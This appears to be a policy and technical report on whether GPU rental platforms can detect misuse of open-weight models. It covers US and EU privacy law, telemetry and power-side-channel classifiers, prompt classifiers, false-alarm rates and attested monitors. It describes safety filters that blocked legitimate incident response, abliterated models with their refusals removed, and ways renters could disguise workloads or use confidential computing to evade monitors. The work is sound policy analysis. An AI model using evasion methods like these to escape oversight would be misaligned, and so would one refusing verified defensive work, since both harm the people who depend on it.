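Mistaking legitimate work for misuse could do more damage on a rented machine than in a closed model. When a closed model wrongly refuses a prompt, the customer can try another model. If a platform wrongly shut down a machine during a security investigation, the security team could lose the model and its working files while the intruder still had access.

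But the case can't show that monitoring by GPU rental platforms would fail, because no such platform was involved. The safeguards belonged to companies that ran their own models, and Hugging Face used its own hardware. The safeguards also blocked requests automatically, whereas an employee who received a platform's alarms could have phoned Hugging Face and learned within minutes what was happening.

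The team had no way to prove who they were. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* argues that the provider could have made a narrow exception if it had been able to verify that the logs came from Hugging Face's own systems. OpenMined is promoting its own technology for this, but others saw a similar problem. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, complained that no leading provider offered legitimate incident responders a verified way around the safeguards.

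So the incident is better evidence against filters that ignore customers' identities than against identity checks, which it may even support. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to have ready a model that they can run themselves.

It also does not show how the benefits of unmonitored models compare with the harms. GLM-5.2 helped a defender in July, but an attacker could have downloaded the same file.

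### What the Stored Communications Act allows

The main US law on data held by online services is the Stored Communications Act (SCA) of 1986. Congress thought it necessary because the Supreme Court had decided in 1976 that bank customers could not contest the disclosure of their bank records, and information held by a computer company might have just as little constitutional protection (U.S. Senate, 1986).

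The Act applies to any "remote computing service", meaning a company that offers computer storage or processing to the public over an electronic communications system. A GPU rental platform easily fits this definition. In its comments on the 2024 cloud identity rule, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, argued that most of the cloud companies covered by the rule would also fit it, and opposed parts of the rule for that reason (CDT, 2024).

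In *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, Pell and Salgado (2024) count both prompts and the data an organisation uploads to a cloud machine as protected "content". The U.S. Code's *Title 18* (2018) also covers material "created by means of computer processing" of what the customer sent, which seems to include a model's replies. Prompts from a renter's end users are less clearly covered, because the provision refers to communications from the service's own subscribers or customers.

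The Stored Communications Act (SCA) restricts disclosing content much more than reading it. A platform may not knowingly disclose protected content to anyone else unless an exception applies. The separate offence of accessing stored communications without authorisation doesn't cover conduct that the service provider has authorised. A platform could therefore read a prompt without violating the SCA, but still violate it by showing the prompt to the police.

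Suppose a platform scans its rented machines and finds a renter planning an attack. The main exceptions would help it as follows.

| Exception | Would it let the platform disclose what it found? |
|---|---|
| The customer consents | Yes, if the renter validly agreed to disclosure, perhaps in the terms of service |
| Disclosure is necessary to provide the service or protect the platform's rights or property | Probably, if the renter is attacking the platform, but doubtful if the victim is someone else |
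| The platform came across evidence of a crime inadvertently | Probably not, because it was searching for such evidence |
| The platform believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury | Yes, to a government body, for a planned release of a pathogen or some attacks on hospitals, but not for ordinary fraud |

Another exception covers reports of child sexual abuse material to the US clearing house for such reports. Oddly, the provision on inadvertent discovery lets an engineer report a fraud found by chance while repairing a machine, but a platform that looks for fraud systematically may need the customer's consent.

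The SCA's rules are looser for records other than content. A platform may give account details to any private party, so the SCA would not stop platforms from sharing lists of banned customers. It may give them to the government only with consent, in an emergency, in response to a legal demand or under another exception. Police who have traced an attack to a platform can normally get the account holder's name and payment details with a subpoena, though CDT notes that records of internet addresses may require a court order. They generally need a warrant for content.

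### How a right to look can weaken privacy

The protection for processing services applies to content that a company holds "solely" to provide storage or processing, and only if the company has no authority to access that content to provide any other service. A customer who agrees to a monitoring clause in the contract could therefore lose this protection for its data.

A California appeals court gave this condition a very broad effect in 2024. Prosecutors had charged Adrian Pina with murdering his brother, and Pina's lawyers wanted the brother's messages from Snap and Meta. Both companies said the SCA prevented them from handing over the messages. The judges concluded that the SCA did not cover the companies because they could access and use customers' information for their own business purposes.

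The ruling concerned social media, but Pell and Salgado see no obvious limit to its reasoning. If an email company got permission to scan for malware or known child abuse images, everything it scanned could lose the Act's protection. The company could then sell the messages, and lawyers in a divorce or contract dispute could demand them from it.

A GPU rental platform that reserved the right to scan for misuse might have the same problem. A clause aimed at criminals could also remove legal protection from a hospital's patient notes. On this reading, a platform whose terms give it no access to customers' data offers them both a legal and a technical advantage.

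Pell and Salgado think the court was wrong, because looking for illegal content or security risks is another form of processing. Salgado has advised Meta on such issues, so this is not a neutral opinion. But EFF and CDT made a similar argument in a letter to the California Supreme Court (EFF, 2024). That court agreed to review the decision, and EFF, CDT and Mozilla then filed a brief urging it to restore the protection.

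Supporters of monitoring can reply that legislation could easily fix this problem. A law that authorised platforms to scan could also state that scanning doesn't affect the SCA's protection. Without that provision, a platform would risk its customers' privacy every time it broadened its terms.

### Prompts in transit

The Wiretap Act covers the capture of communications in transit. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy*, it is generally a federal crime to use a device to capture other people's communications without court approval or one party's prior consent. The penalties include up to five years in prison and, for organisations, fines of up to $500,000.

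Courts generally apply the Wiretap Act to messages captured during transmission and the Stored Communications Act (SCA) to stored messages. A platform that copied prompts as they arrived would face the Wiretap Act, while one that read the renter's saved chat logs would mainly face the SCA. Most traffic to a rented machine is encrypted, so the platform would have to place its software inside the machine or in the layer beneath it to capture readable prompts.

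Consent is a platform's simplest legal defence for monitoring. A renter who types prompts into a model can agree to monitoring in the contract. A renter who runs a chatbot is a party to the end users' conversations and can probably consent under federal law, but California and some other states require everyone in the conversation to consent.

The U.S. Code's *Title 18* (2023) also makes an exception for service providers, whose employees may intercept communications when this is a necessary part of running the service or protecting the provider's rights or property. The provision forbids random monitoring by providers of "wire" services, but that restriction does not apply to typed prompts because "wire" communications are those that carry the human voice.

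This exception would help a platform defending its own network. It is a much weaker basis for reading all prompts in case a renter is defrauding strangers, since the platform can run the service and protect its property without reading them.

### When the state requires the search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. It does not bind a private company that decides on its own to scan customers' data. But if the government makes the company scan, a court may treat the company as the government's agent.

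The Supreme Court applied this reasoning to private railways in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). Federal rules required the railways to test staff for drugs after serious accidents and authorised other tests. The Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied even to the optional tests, because the government had done so much to encourage them. It then upheld the programme as reasonable, so a search can count as governmental and still be lawful.

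The question arose online in *United States v. Ackerman* (2016). AOL's automatic filter matched one image in an email to a known picture of child sexual abuse, and the company forwarded the email to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. An analyst there opened the email and all four attachments, including three that the filter had not matched. A federal appeals court held that the centre was a governmental entity or, failing that, a government agent, and that opening the email was a search. Ackerman's conviction survived because a later ruling found that investigators had acted in good faith.

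In Ackerman's case, AOL had chosen to run its filter. A law that required GPU rental platforms to scan every prompt and report suspicious renters would give defendants a stronger argument than Ackerman had, because the government would have required the first search. Prosecutors could then lose their evidence against someone who had planned an attack. For child abuse images, Congress has avoided part of this problem by requiring companies to report what they find but not to search for it.

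The objection is weaker for identity checks. Courts have long given people less protection for records that a business keeps about its customers, though the Supreme Court narrowed this principle in a 2018 case about mobile phone locations. What the government does with the records also matters. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, has challenged investigators' practice of making email companies copy private accounts without a warrant. In one case, investigators took nine months to return with a warrant for the emails.

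### Scanning under EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. If a hospital rents a machine to summarise patients' notes, the hospital is the controller and the platform is normally its processor.

Under Article 28, a processor may handle personal data only on the controller's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise. A platform that scanned the notes for signs of misuse would be pursuing its own purpose, so it would count as a controller for that use of the data and need its own legal basis.

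Article 6 lists the possible bases, and none fits well:

- **Consent:** The hospital can sign the platform's contract, but it can't consent on behalf of thousands of patients.
- **Legal obligation:** This would require a duty in EU or national law. A US statute would not be enough, and a European one would have to get around the EU's ban on general monitoring duties for hosts.
- **Legitimate interests:** A platform has a genuine interest in security and preventing fraud, but the scanning must be necessary and must not override the interests of the people concerned. Reading every renter's data to find a few criminals would be hard to justify if a narrower measure would work.

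Processing health data also requires an exception under Article 9, and an ordinary legitimate interest does not qualify. Article 10 restricts the handling of data about criminal offences, which a misuse monitor would collect on purpose.

A renter could solve most of these problems by instructing the platform to scan. A company worried about how people use its chatbot might buy such a service. Someone renting a machine to write phishing emails would not, so scanning on instruction would miss the people whom supporters of platform monitoring most want to catch.

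A platform that reads prompts to look for misuse also processes any personal data in them, which the GDPR protects. A prompt asking for malicious code may fall outside the GDPR, but the platform can't tell which prompts contain personal data until it has read them.

### Which objections apply to which practice

| Objection | Checking identity | Reading telemetry | Reading content |
|---|---|---|---|
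| Exposes private speech | Ends anonymity, but reveals no prompts | Very little | Yes |
| Cannot tell defender from attacker | Helps to tell them apart | Yes | Often |
| Creates data worth stealing | Yes, copies of documents especially | Some commercial information | Yes, potentially everything |
| Stored Communications Act | Limits disclosure to the government | Limits disclosure to the government | Limits disclosure to anyone |
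| Wiretap Act | No | Unlikely | Yes, for prompts in transit |
| Fourth Amendment, if compelled | Weaker | Largely untested | Strong |
| GDPR | Applies, and limits how much a platform keeps | Applies if the readings relate to a person | Applies, and needs a separate legal basis |

#### Checking identity

The comments on the 2024 proposal are the fullest collection of objections to identity checks. CDT supported the goal of keeping foreign hackers off US servers and did not think keeping identity records would violate the SCA. But it objected to a separate duty to report foreigners who trained large AI models, because it would give the Commerce Department customer details without a subpoena.

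CDT also noted that customers claiming the exemption for Americans would have to prove they were citizens or permanent residents, which a driver's licence doesn't show. Platforms would probably ask for a passport or green card and keep a copy in case of an audit. CDT worried particularly about journalists and dissidents, and wanted platforms to destroy the documents promptly after checking them. A rule that covered everyone could be less intrusive in this respect, because the platform would need the customer's name but not their immigration status.

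The rule's stated scope was another problem. i2Coalition argued that the definition of a cloud service was loose enough to cover blogging sites, and Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) called the rule a threat to free speech online. People have a strong claim to publish a blog anonymously but a weaker one to rent eight H200s anonymously, so limiting the rule to large machines would answer much of this objection.

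Critics also argue that identity checks don't work. i2Coalition quoted a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which concluded in 2023 that the proposed checks were unlikely to reduce foreign hackers' abuse of US infrastructure. Voci (2024), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, explained that such hackers take over legitimate accounts and so appear to be American customers. Voci also rejected the comparison with banks, which have international standards for identity checks that the cloud industry lacks.

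Supporters can reply that this evidence concerns state-backed and professional hackers, while checks are most likely to stop careless amateurs. But i2Coalition was right that the government had no reliable data on how much abuse the checks would prevent, and supporters of checks for GPU renters still need to supply such data.

The parties also disagreed about cost. The Commerce Department estimated that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39, while i2Coalition cited a survey in which global banks spent between $500 and $4,500 per check. The banks' checks are probably much more thorough than a check on a GPU renter would need to be. But even $39 would add about 18% to the $212 bill for renting eight H200s for five hours.

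Allison and Triolo (2024) pointed out in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* that the proposal would also let the US government force a cloud company to close or refuse certain foreign accounts. They expected allies to resent that power and reported that French experts had already raised concerns about privacy and trade secrets. CDT warned that customers who left US platforms might end up with less secure ones.

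The alternatives that industry groups preferred were not always better for privacy. The Chamber favoured programmes to deter abuse, including log analysis and software that monitors individual machines for suspicious behaviour. The 2024 proposal would have exempted platforms with approved programmes from the identity checks. For an honest renter, a single passport check could be less intrusive than a month of monitoring by security software.

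#### Reading content

Supporters of letting platforms read content can point out that automated scanning is already common. Email companies scan for malware, and AWS may scan prompts that customers send to models on Bedrock. If employees see only what the software flags, no one else reads most of what customers write.

That is a fair defence of scanning on a managed endpoint, where the platform has to receive the prompt to answer it. To scan a rented machine, the platform would have to enter a system that is meant to be under the customer's control. A determined misuser could also switch to confidential computing, which prevents the platform from reading the workload, so the platform would mostly be scanning legitimate customers.

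Few proposals for platform duties would require platforms to read customers' prompts, and Heim and colleagues would rely on identity and records of computing use instead. It is easier to defend a narrower power under which police with a warrant could ask a platform to preserve or copy one suspect's machine. This would leave everyone else's prompts alone, but police would first need other evidence to identify the suspect.

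#### Reading telemetry

Collecting telemetry is much less intrusive than inspecting content. Platforms need some of it to bill customers and keep machines from overheating, and power-use data doesn't reveal what a patient told a doctor. Telemetry can still reveal commercial secrets, such as when a company has started training a new model and how large the effort is. Platforms that also develop AI, such as Google and Amazon, would have an interest in this information about their competitors.

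A platform would reduce this danger if it kept detailed readings for only a few days, barred its own AI teams from seeing them and required a specific reason to link them to a customer's name. The SCA would prevent the platform from routinely passing the results to the government, since they would probably count as records about a customer.

The harder objection is that the readings may be too crude to act on. A security team using GLM-5.3 to study an attack could put almost the same load on the GPUs as a criminal using it to carry one out. A platform that shut down machines based on these readings would repeat the mistake that locked Hugging Face out of the closed models, with even less information.

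## What a GPU platform can detect without reading prompts

A GPU rental platform can monitor more than telemetry. Its options range from payment records, which reveal almost nothing about a renter's work, to classifiers that read every prompt. The table lists them roughly in order of how much they reveal.

| Signal | What the platform measures | What it can infer | Cost to privacy | Cost in speed |
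|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account and payment | Name, card, login addresses, hours rented | Who is renting, payment fraud, the return of banned customers | Low, beyond the identity check itself | None |
| Network traffic | Addresses, volumes and timing | Large downloads, attacks on other networks, sometimes the topic of a chat | Low for totals, high for fine detail | Almost none |
| Telemetry | Power, memory use and load, about once a second | Training, inference or other work | Low, apart from some commercial information | Almost none |
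| Performance counters | Operations within each small GPU program | The kind and rough size of a model | Moderate | Very high |
| Physical signals | Current in the power cable, up to millions of times a second | Training, inference or other work | Low so far, uncertain at finer detail | None, but each GPU needs a probe |
| Known weights | Files on disk or data in memory | Which model the renter has | High, because the platform opens customers' files | Small |
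| Prompt classifiers | The text itself | Whether a request looks harmful | Highest | Small |

### Account, payment and network records

A platform already collects renters' account details, payments and hours of use for billing, so it can check them for signs of misuse at almost no extra cost. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) makes this point about companies that host AI models for customers, which bill by the transaction and so already keep records from which monitoring could start.

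These records mostly reveal payment fraud. A platform can notice that ten new accounts share one card, or that a banned user has returned under a new email address. But someone who pays with their own card and then has GLM-5.3 write phishing emails looks like any other customer.

A platform that logs the addresses and volumes of network traffic could guess which model a renter has downloaded. Downloading GLM-5.3 from Hugging Face, for example, transfers about 756 GB. The platform couldn't tell the original from an abliterated copy, because removing a model's refusals changes the values of its weights but normally not their number.

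Outgoing traffic can show an attack in progress. If a rented machine tries to log in to thousands of other companies' servers, the platform can notice the connections without knowing that a model is directing them. This is probably the best evidence of harm a platform can get without reading content, because it shows the attack itself rather than the software behind it. But it only helps detect hacking, spam and similar abuse. It does not reveal when someone asks a model about pathogens, and it can make an authorised security test look like an attack.

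Very detailed traffic analysis can reveal the content of prompts and replies. Chatbots usually send their replies in small pieces as the model writes them, and encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of each piece. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a method of inferring a prompt's topic from those sizes and timings. *NetEcho* (2025) reconstructs both prompts and replies, with an average success rate of 95%. A platform that used such methods would be eavesdropping, and most objections to reading prompts would apply. Even a correct guess at the topic would not reveal the user's purpose, since a toxicologist and a poisoner could ask about the same substances.

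### Telemetry and performance counters

Workload classification uses telemetry or other outside signals to infer what kind of job a GPU is running. Most research on it is about detecting whether a GPU is training a model, because governments have considered limits on large training runs and would need a way to check compliance.

Training uses roughly three times as much energy per token as inference. In inference, the GPU only passes each token forward through the model. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change each weight and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

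*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether ordinary telemetry shows this difference. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and load, all of which Nvidia GPUs supply without slowing the job. Their 1,404 runs covered nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They built a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to recognise training.

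The classifier was 98.2% accurate on runs left out of its training data. It detected 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other runs as training. It was also at least 99% accurate on ordinary work from GPU models missing from its training data, so a platform with several GPU models could use one classifier for all of them.

How easily a platform can get these readings depends on the type of rental. With containers, the platform usually runs the GPU's driver, which supplies the readings, so it can collect them directly. On bare metal and many virtual machines, the renter runs the driver, so the platform has to use readings from the surrounding hardware or trust those from the renter's software.

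For misuse, the larger problem is that Rahman and Tajdari built their classifier to identify the type of workload, such as training or inference, rather than its purpose. If someone used GLM-5.3 to plan a break-in, the classifier would correctly report inference. Training isn't much of a warning sign either. Some people train a model to remove its refusals, but companies also train models for ordinary reasons, such as teaching them the vocabulary of their trade.

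*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to identifying the model. Its system reads performance counters, which record what the GPU does in each small program it runs, such as how much data it loads. These measurements depend on the model's dimensions, so they reveal its size. The released code, sept-usc's *Wave*, checks whether a running model meets a claimed minimum or maximum size, with test data from the RTX 4090, RTX 5080 and H100. A customer could use this to catch a host that charges for a large model but runs a small one.

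Rahman and Tajdari report that WAVE identifies inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy using 24 counters, but adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so a job would take 13 to 54 times as long. At Runpod's price for eight H200s, a five-hour rental costing $212 would become one of 65 to 270 hours, costing about $2,750 to $11,430. No platform could run WAVE continuously. A platform might run it briefly, since the released test for minimum size uses data from only two generated tokens, but a brief check would show only what was running at that moment.

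*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a way to estimate how busy a GPU's processor and memory are without the vendor's counters, by running small timed tasks on the GPU and measuring their speed. This would help a platform that can't trust the normal readings, but it doesn't show what someone is using the GPU for.

### Physical signals

A probe on a GPU's power cable doesn't depend on the renter's software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped one around the supply of a single H200 and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even on models missing from its training data. Training stood out mainly because the step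 that updates the weights causes a short dip in power.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reversed the approach by training a classifier only on permitted work, in this case inference and idling, and flagging anything else. In 23.4 hours of recordings from an H200, the monitor caught all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The model was tiny, at 168 million parameters. A flawed recording of the permitted work could also make the monitor miss hidden training with no sign of a fault.

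These results are better than some specialists had expected. Scher and Thiergart wrote in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that classifying work from signals such as power would probably be difficult if a well-resourced state was trying to hide it. Operators can disguise training as other work, and detection of the hardest disguises fell as low as 43% in Rahman and Tajdari's tests and 48% in Gargiulo and Kulp's. An additional rule raised the 48% to at least 98%.

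At a rate of one false alarm per 8.8 hours on one GPU, a platform with 10,000 GPUs would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The true rate could be much higher or lower, since one alarm is very little data.

Kimpson's approach also requires someone to declare what each GPU will do. A dishonest AI developer might lie about this, but a fraudster renting eight H200s could truthfully declare that the GPUs would run GLM-5.3 all day, and the current in the cable would match the declaration.

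Power readings can't reliably show how much computation took place either. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple equation:

P = r × F + P₀

A meter shows only the total power draw, which is the number of operations per second times the energy each operation takes, plus the power used for everything else, such as cooling and idle power. Because the energy per operation changes with the number format and the data, a few high-energy operations can draw the same power as many low-energy ones.

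They then calculated how much computation could be hidden from a perfect power meter. On Nvidia's A100, the worst case was 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared number format. The figure fell to 0.059 when the inspector had much more access, including the ability to rerun the declared work. A platform with only a power meter would have trouble confirming how many tokens a renter's model had produced, and would learn nothing about their content.

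Physical probes don't slow the GPU, but someone has to install and protect one for each card. A company that owns its data centres could do that, but a marketplace such as Vast.ai would have to rely on the people who own the machines.

These signals might also reveal what users write. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work that reconstructed users' text from records of which parts of a mixture-of-experts model each token activated, and GLM-5.3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Gargiulo and Kulp didn't try to recover text from their own recordings, but the possibility is a reason for platforms to store coarse readings and discard fine ones.

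### Harmful and harmless prompts put the same load on a GPU

In experiments, telemetry, performance counters and power readings have distinguished training from inference or narrowed down which model was running. None of these experiments distinguished a harmful prompt from a harmless one.

To write each token, the GPU multiplies large arrays of numbers by the model's weights, whatever the text is about. A phishing email and a bank's genuine newsletter of the same length therefore need almost the same amount of computation, memory and time.

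Patterns over a longer period might reveal a little more. An agent breaking into a network would probably send the model many requests over several hours, with pauses while its tools run. A coding agent fixing bugs overnight does the same. A classifier might find a subtler difference between them, but the experiments so far have not tested for one.

### Recognising known weights

A platform could instead look for the model on the renter's machine. The simplest way is to compare hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from a file's contents. Hugging Face displays a hash for each large weight file, so the platform could hash the files on a renter's disk and check the results against a list of published hashes.

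An exact copy of GLM-5.3 would match a list of known file hashes, but an altered copy would not, because changing a single number produces a completely different hash. The list would need a separate entry for each abliterated copy on the hubs, and a copy that someone altered privately would never appear on it. A platform could instead compare samples of the weights, since an abliterated model keeps most of its original values, but it would have to read much more of the customer's data.

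Google Cloud already scans the memory of customers' virtual machines for cryptocurrency miners and for rootkits, malware that hides deep in the operating system. It does this with VM Threat Detection, a tool built into its hypervisor. The scans are on by default for organisations with the premium version of Google's security service, but those organisations can turn them off.

The tool exists mainly to protect customers from intruders who mine cryptocurrency at their expense. A renter who was misusing a model would turn it off, so a platform that wanted to find abliterated models would have to make it compulsory. The platform would also have to scan GPU memory, where most of a running model sits. AWS says scans of this kind are impossible on its platform.

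Some researchers have tried to identify a model from its effects on the GPU, without opening any files. In a thesis at the Polytechnic University of Milan, Motta (2026) reported an F1 score of 0.96 for models with clearly different architectures but only 0.63 for models with similar ones. The F1 score accounts for both missed and mistaken identifications, and a perfect score is 1. An abliterated copy normally has exactly the same architecture as the original, so the two should be even harder to tell apart.

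A platform can identify a model more easily when whoever runs it cooperates. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts models, offers a system called Modelwrap that lets customers verify with each request that Tinfoil is using a specific, unaltered set of weights. A platform could ask renters for similar proof, but renters with something to hide would be reluctant to provide it.

Even if a platform could recognize models perfectly, it would learn only that a renter has GLM-5.3, which most people run for lawful reasons. An abliterated copy is a stronger sign of misuse, though security researchers use such copies too. Recognition would be more useful for deciding which renters need an identity check or for enforcing a ban on a particular model, but the platform would have to search every customer's disks or memory.

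### Prompt classifiers on managed endpoints

On a managed endpoint, the platform receives every prompt, so it can use a classifier, usually a smaller model, to score each one for signs of misuse. If the score is above a threshold, the platform can block the request or alert an employee.

When Javadi and colleagues proposed misuse monitoring in 2020, hosted AI mostly meant services such as translation and face recognition. They listed the information a host could use, from request metadata (time, address and size) to the images a customer sent and the results the customer received. Much of their analysis needed only the metadata. For instance, a customer who sent a very large number of face-recognition requests might be running mass surveillance.

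Microsoft already capped the rate of requests to its face service, and Amazon limited detection to 100 faces per image. Javadi and colleagues stressed that unusual patterns only suggest misuse. They also expected some hosts to hesitate to monitor, because customers might object and monitoring could increase a host's legal liability.

Counting requests is a better way to detect misuse of face recognition than misuse of language models, because surveillance requires many requests. A single reply from a language model can be dangerous, and a customer sending a million requests may be translating product descriptions. Hosts of language models therefore classify the text. AWS reserves the right to do this on Bedrock, and the developers of closed models have disclosed more about how they look for patterns over time.

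Anthropic requires business customers who use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to let it keep their data for 30 days, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). This makes it possible to compare requests that look innocent on their own. But some customers have promised their clients that nobody else will store the clients' information.

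OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an alternative called Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for misuse across a customer's related requests, while the text stays on the customer's own infrastructure or in storage encrypted with keys that the customer controls. If the systems find something, OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity. The customer gets the full alert and can share the text to appeal. As an exception, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review.

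OpenAI was testing the system with early customers in August 2026 and planned to begin releasing it in September, along with a technical paper. The system applies to OpenAI's own API, but a platform that hosts open-weight models on managed endpoints could build something similar. That would not cover customers who run the same model themselves on a rented machine.

### Why most alarms would be false

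A platform's classifier would have the same problem as a renter's chatbot filter: because misuse is rare, most of its alarms would be false. Take an invented example in which a platform handles 1,000,000 sessions and 100 of them are harmful. The classifier detects 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

True alarms: 0.90 × 100 = 90

False alarms: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

Total: 90 + 9,999 = 10,089

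Only 0.9% of the alarms, or about one in 112, are real. If an employee spent five minutes on each, reviewing them would take about 840 hours. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to

90 ÷ 999,900 ≈ 0.009%

or about one harmless session in 11,000. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of work that wasn't training. A misuse detector with that rate would raise about 30,600 false alarms here, and only one alarm in 341 would be real.

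A second check can remove most false alarms. If the platform ran all 10,089 alarms through another classifier that was equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones would remain, so 45% would be real. In practice, the two classifiers would often make the same mistakes. For example, both would probably flag the attack log that Hugging Face needed to analyse.

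False alarms do more damage on rented machines, where the platform can't refuse individual requests. If it automatically acted on every alarm in the example, it would shut down 9,999 harmless sessions to stop 90 harmful ones.

### How confidential computing blinds the platform

Renters can prevent a platform from scanning their memory or prompts by using confidential computing, which relies on a protected area of the processor called a trusted execution environment. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, describe the usual arrangement, which works as follows:

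1. The processor starts the renter's virtual machine inside the protected area and encrypts its memory.
2. The virtual machine checks the GPU and extends the protection to it.
3. The hardware records hashes of the software and settings that the virtual machine started with, and signs them with a key rooted in the chip. This signed evidence makes remote attestation possible, which means proving to someone elsewhere what software is running.
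4. The renter's own computer checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the hashes with the ones it expects.
5. If everything matches, the renter sends the prompts through an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.

The renter no longer has to trust the platform's promise not to look, but must trust the chip maker. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which proposes running safety tests on models inside such hardware, also notes this reliance on the chip maker.

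The platform still has the account records, traffic volumes and power readings, and can still switch the machine off. How much telemetry it keeps depends partly on the processor. *TEEcorrelate* explains that Intel restricts the platform's access to performance counters for protected machines, which makes unusual behaviour harder to spot. AMD leaves them open, which helps monitoring but can leak information about the protected work.

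Confidential computing used to be impractical for large models but now slows them only slightly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that it slows inference by under 7% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and by almost nothing on a 70-billion-parameter one. According to the paper, chip makers achieved this partly by giving up resistance to physical attacks. Confidential computing is therefore less reassuring on a peer-to-peer marketplace, where a stranger has the machine at home, than in a large company's data centre.

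### A monitor inside the protected area

Attestation can also prove to the platform which software a renter is running. The platform could publish the code of an inference server with a built-in misuse classifier and let renters run only that software on its confidential machines. The hardware would attest that the renter had started exactly that version. The classifier would read every prompt inside the protected area and send the platform a short report, such as "hacking, high severity", only when it found a violation. Renters could check the published code first to confirm that it sent nothing else.

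Researchers have built several of the parts needed for a compulsory monitor. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, designed a system that hides prompts and replies from the cloud company. In their tests, the share of tokens an attacker could reconstruct fell from over 97.5% to an average of 1.34%. They point out that the cloud company can still restrict customers to a small set of approved software without being able to read what they do with it. The company would need this power to make a monitor compulsory.

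The renter would also want proof of what the monitor reported. Shiina and colleagues' prototype, CORDE, runs on an H100 and lets user data leave the protected area only after the software records the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log the user can inspect. If the company tampers with the log, the user gets an error. The logging added 0.44% to the time an agent took to finish tasks in a standard test. CORDE doesn't judge whether a prompt is harmful, but it could show a renter every report a misuse monitor sent.

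*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design in which the hardware signs a monitor model's verdict together with the output the monitor evaluated. The recipient can then verify that the verdict came from that monitor and applies to that output. The monitor checks for leaks of private information, but the hardware could sign a verdict on misuse in the same way.

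| Stage | Examples |
|---|---|
| On sale | Confidential virtual machines with GPUs from AWS, Microsoft and Google |
| Tested with early customers | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, for its own models |
| Pilot | Confidential computing for outside oversight of AI, by OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, as Lawfare reports |
| Research prototype | CORDE, and *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source system for serving models privately on Intel processors and H100s |
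| Proposal | A compulsory misuse monitor on rented machines that reports only violations |

The hardware for protected inference is more developed than the services built on it. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google's and AWS's main model services didn't offer protected inference through their APIs, and that Anthropic and OpenAI didn't document any. It still argues that companies could comply if a regulator required protected inference within two or three years.

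The hardest problem on a rented machine is making every prompt pass through the monitor, which would otherwise miss some. The platform would have to lock the whole software setup, so renters couldn't install what they liked. They would get something close to a managed endpoint with better privacy. That might suit a hospital, but not a research group that wants to modify the inference server. If only one platform imposed this restriction, anyone planning to misuse a model would rent from another.

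False alarms would also be harder to resolve. An employee who saw only a category and a severity couldn't tell a security team from an intruder and would have to ask the renter for more information. An honest renter might share the prompt, as under OpenAI's system, but might also refuse because of a promise of confidentiality to patients or clients, so a refusal wouldn't prove misuse.

Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk about OpenAI's work in this area, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the open challenges. Each update that improves the classifier changes its hash, so renters have to check it again. But the hash would also change if a government ordered the platform to change what it searched for, and anyone who inspected the new code could find out.

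### A test that would settle the question

To test whether a platform can detect misuse without reading prompts, researchers would need to compare harmful and harmless uses of the same model on the same hardware. They could run GLM-5.3 on eight H200s and ask one group of people to carry out harmful tasks, such as phishing, against dummy targets. A second group would do similar but legitimate work, such as analysing attack logs, testing a network with permission, or writing marketing emails of the same length as the phishing emails. The two groups would have to match in software, prompt length and hours of use, or a classifier might learn those differences instead of the differences between harmful and legitimate use.

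The researchers would record telemetry, power and traffic totals from every session, train a classifier on some of the participants, and test it on the rest. The key result would be the share of harmful sessions it detects while wrongly flagging no more than one harmless session in 10,000. At roughly that rate, half the alarms in the invented example would be real.

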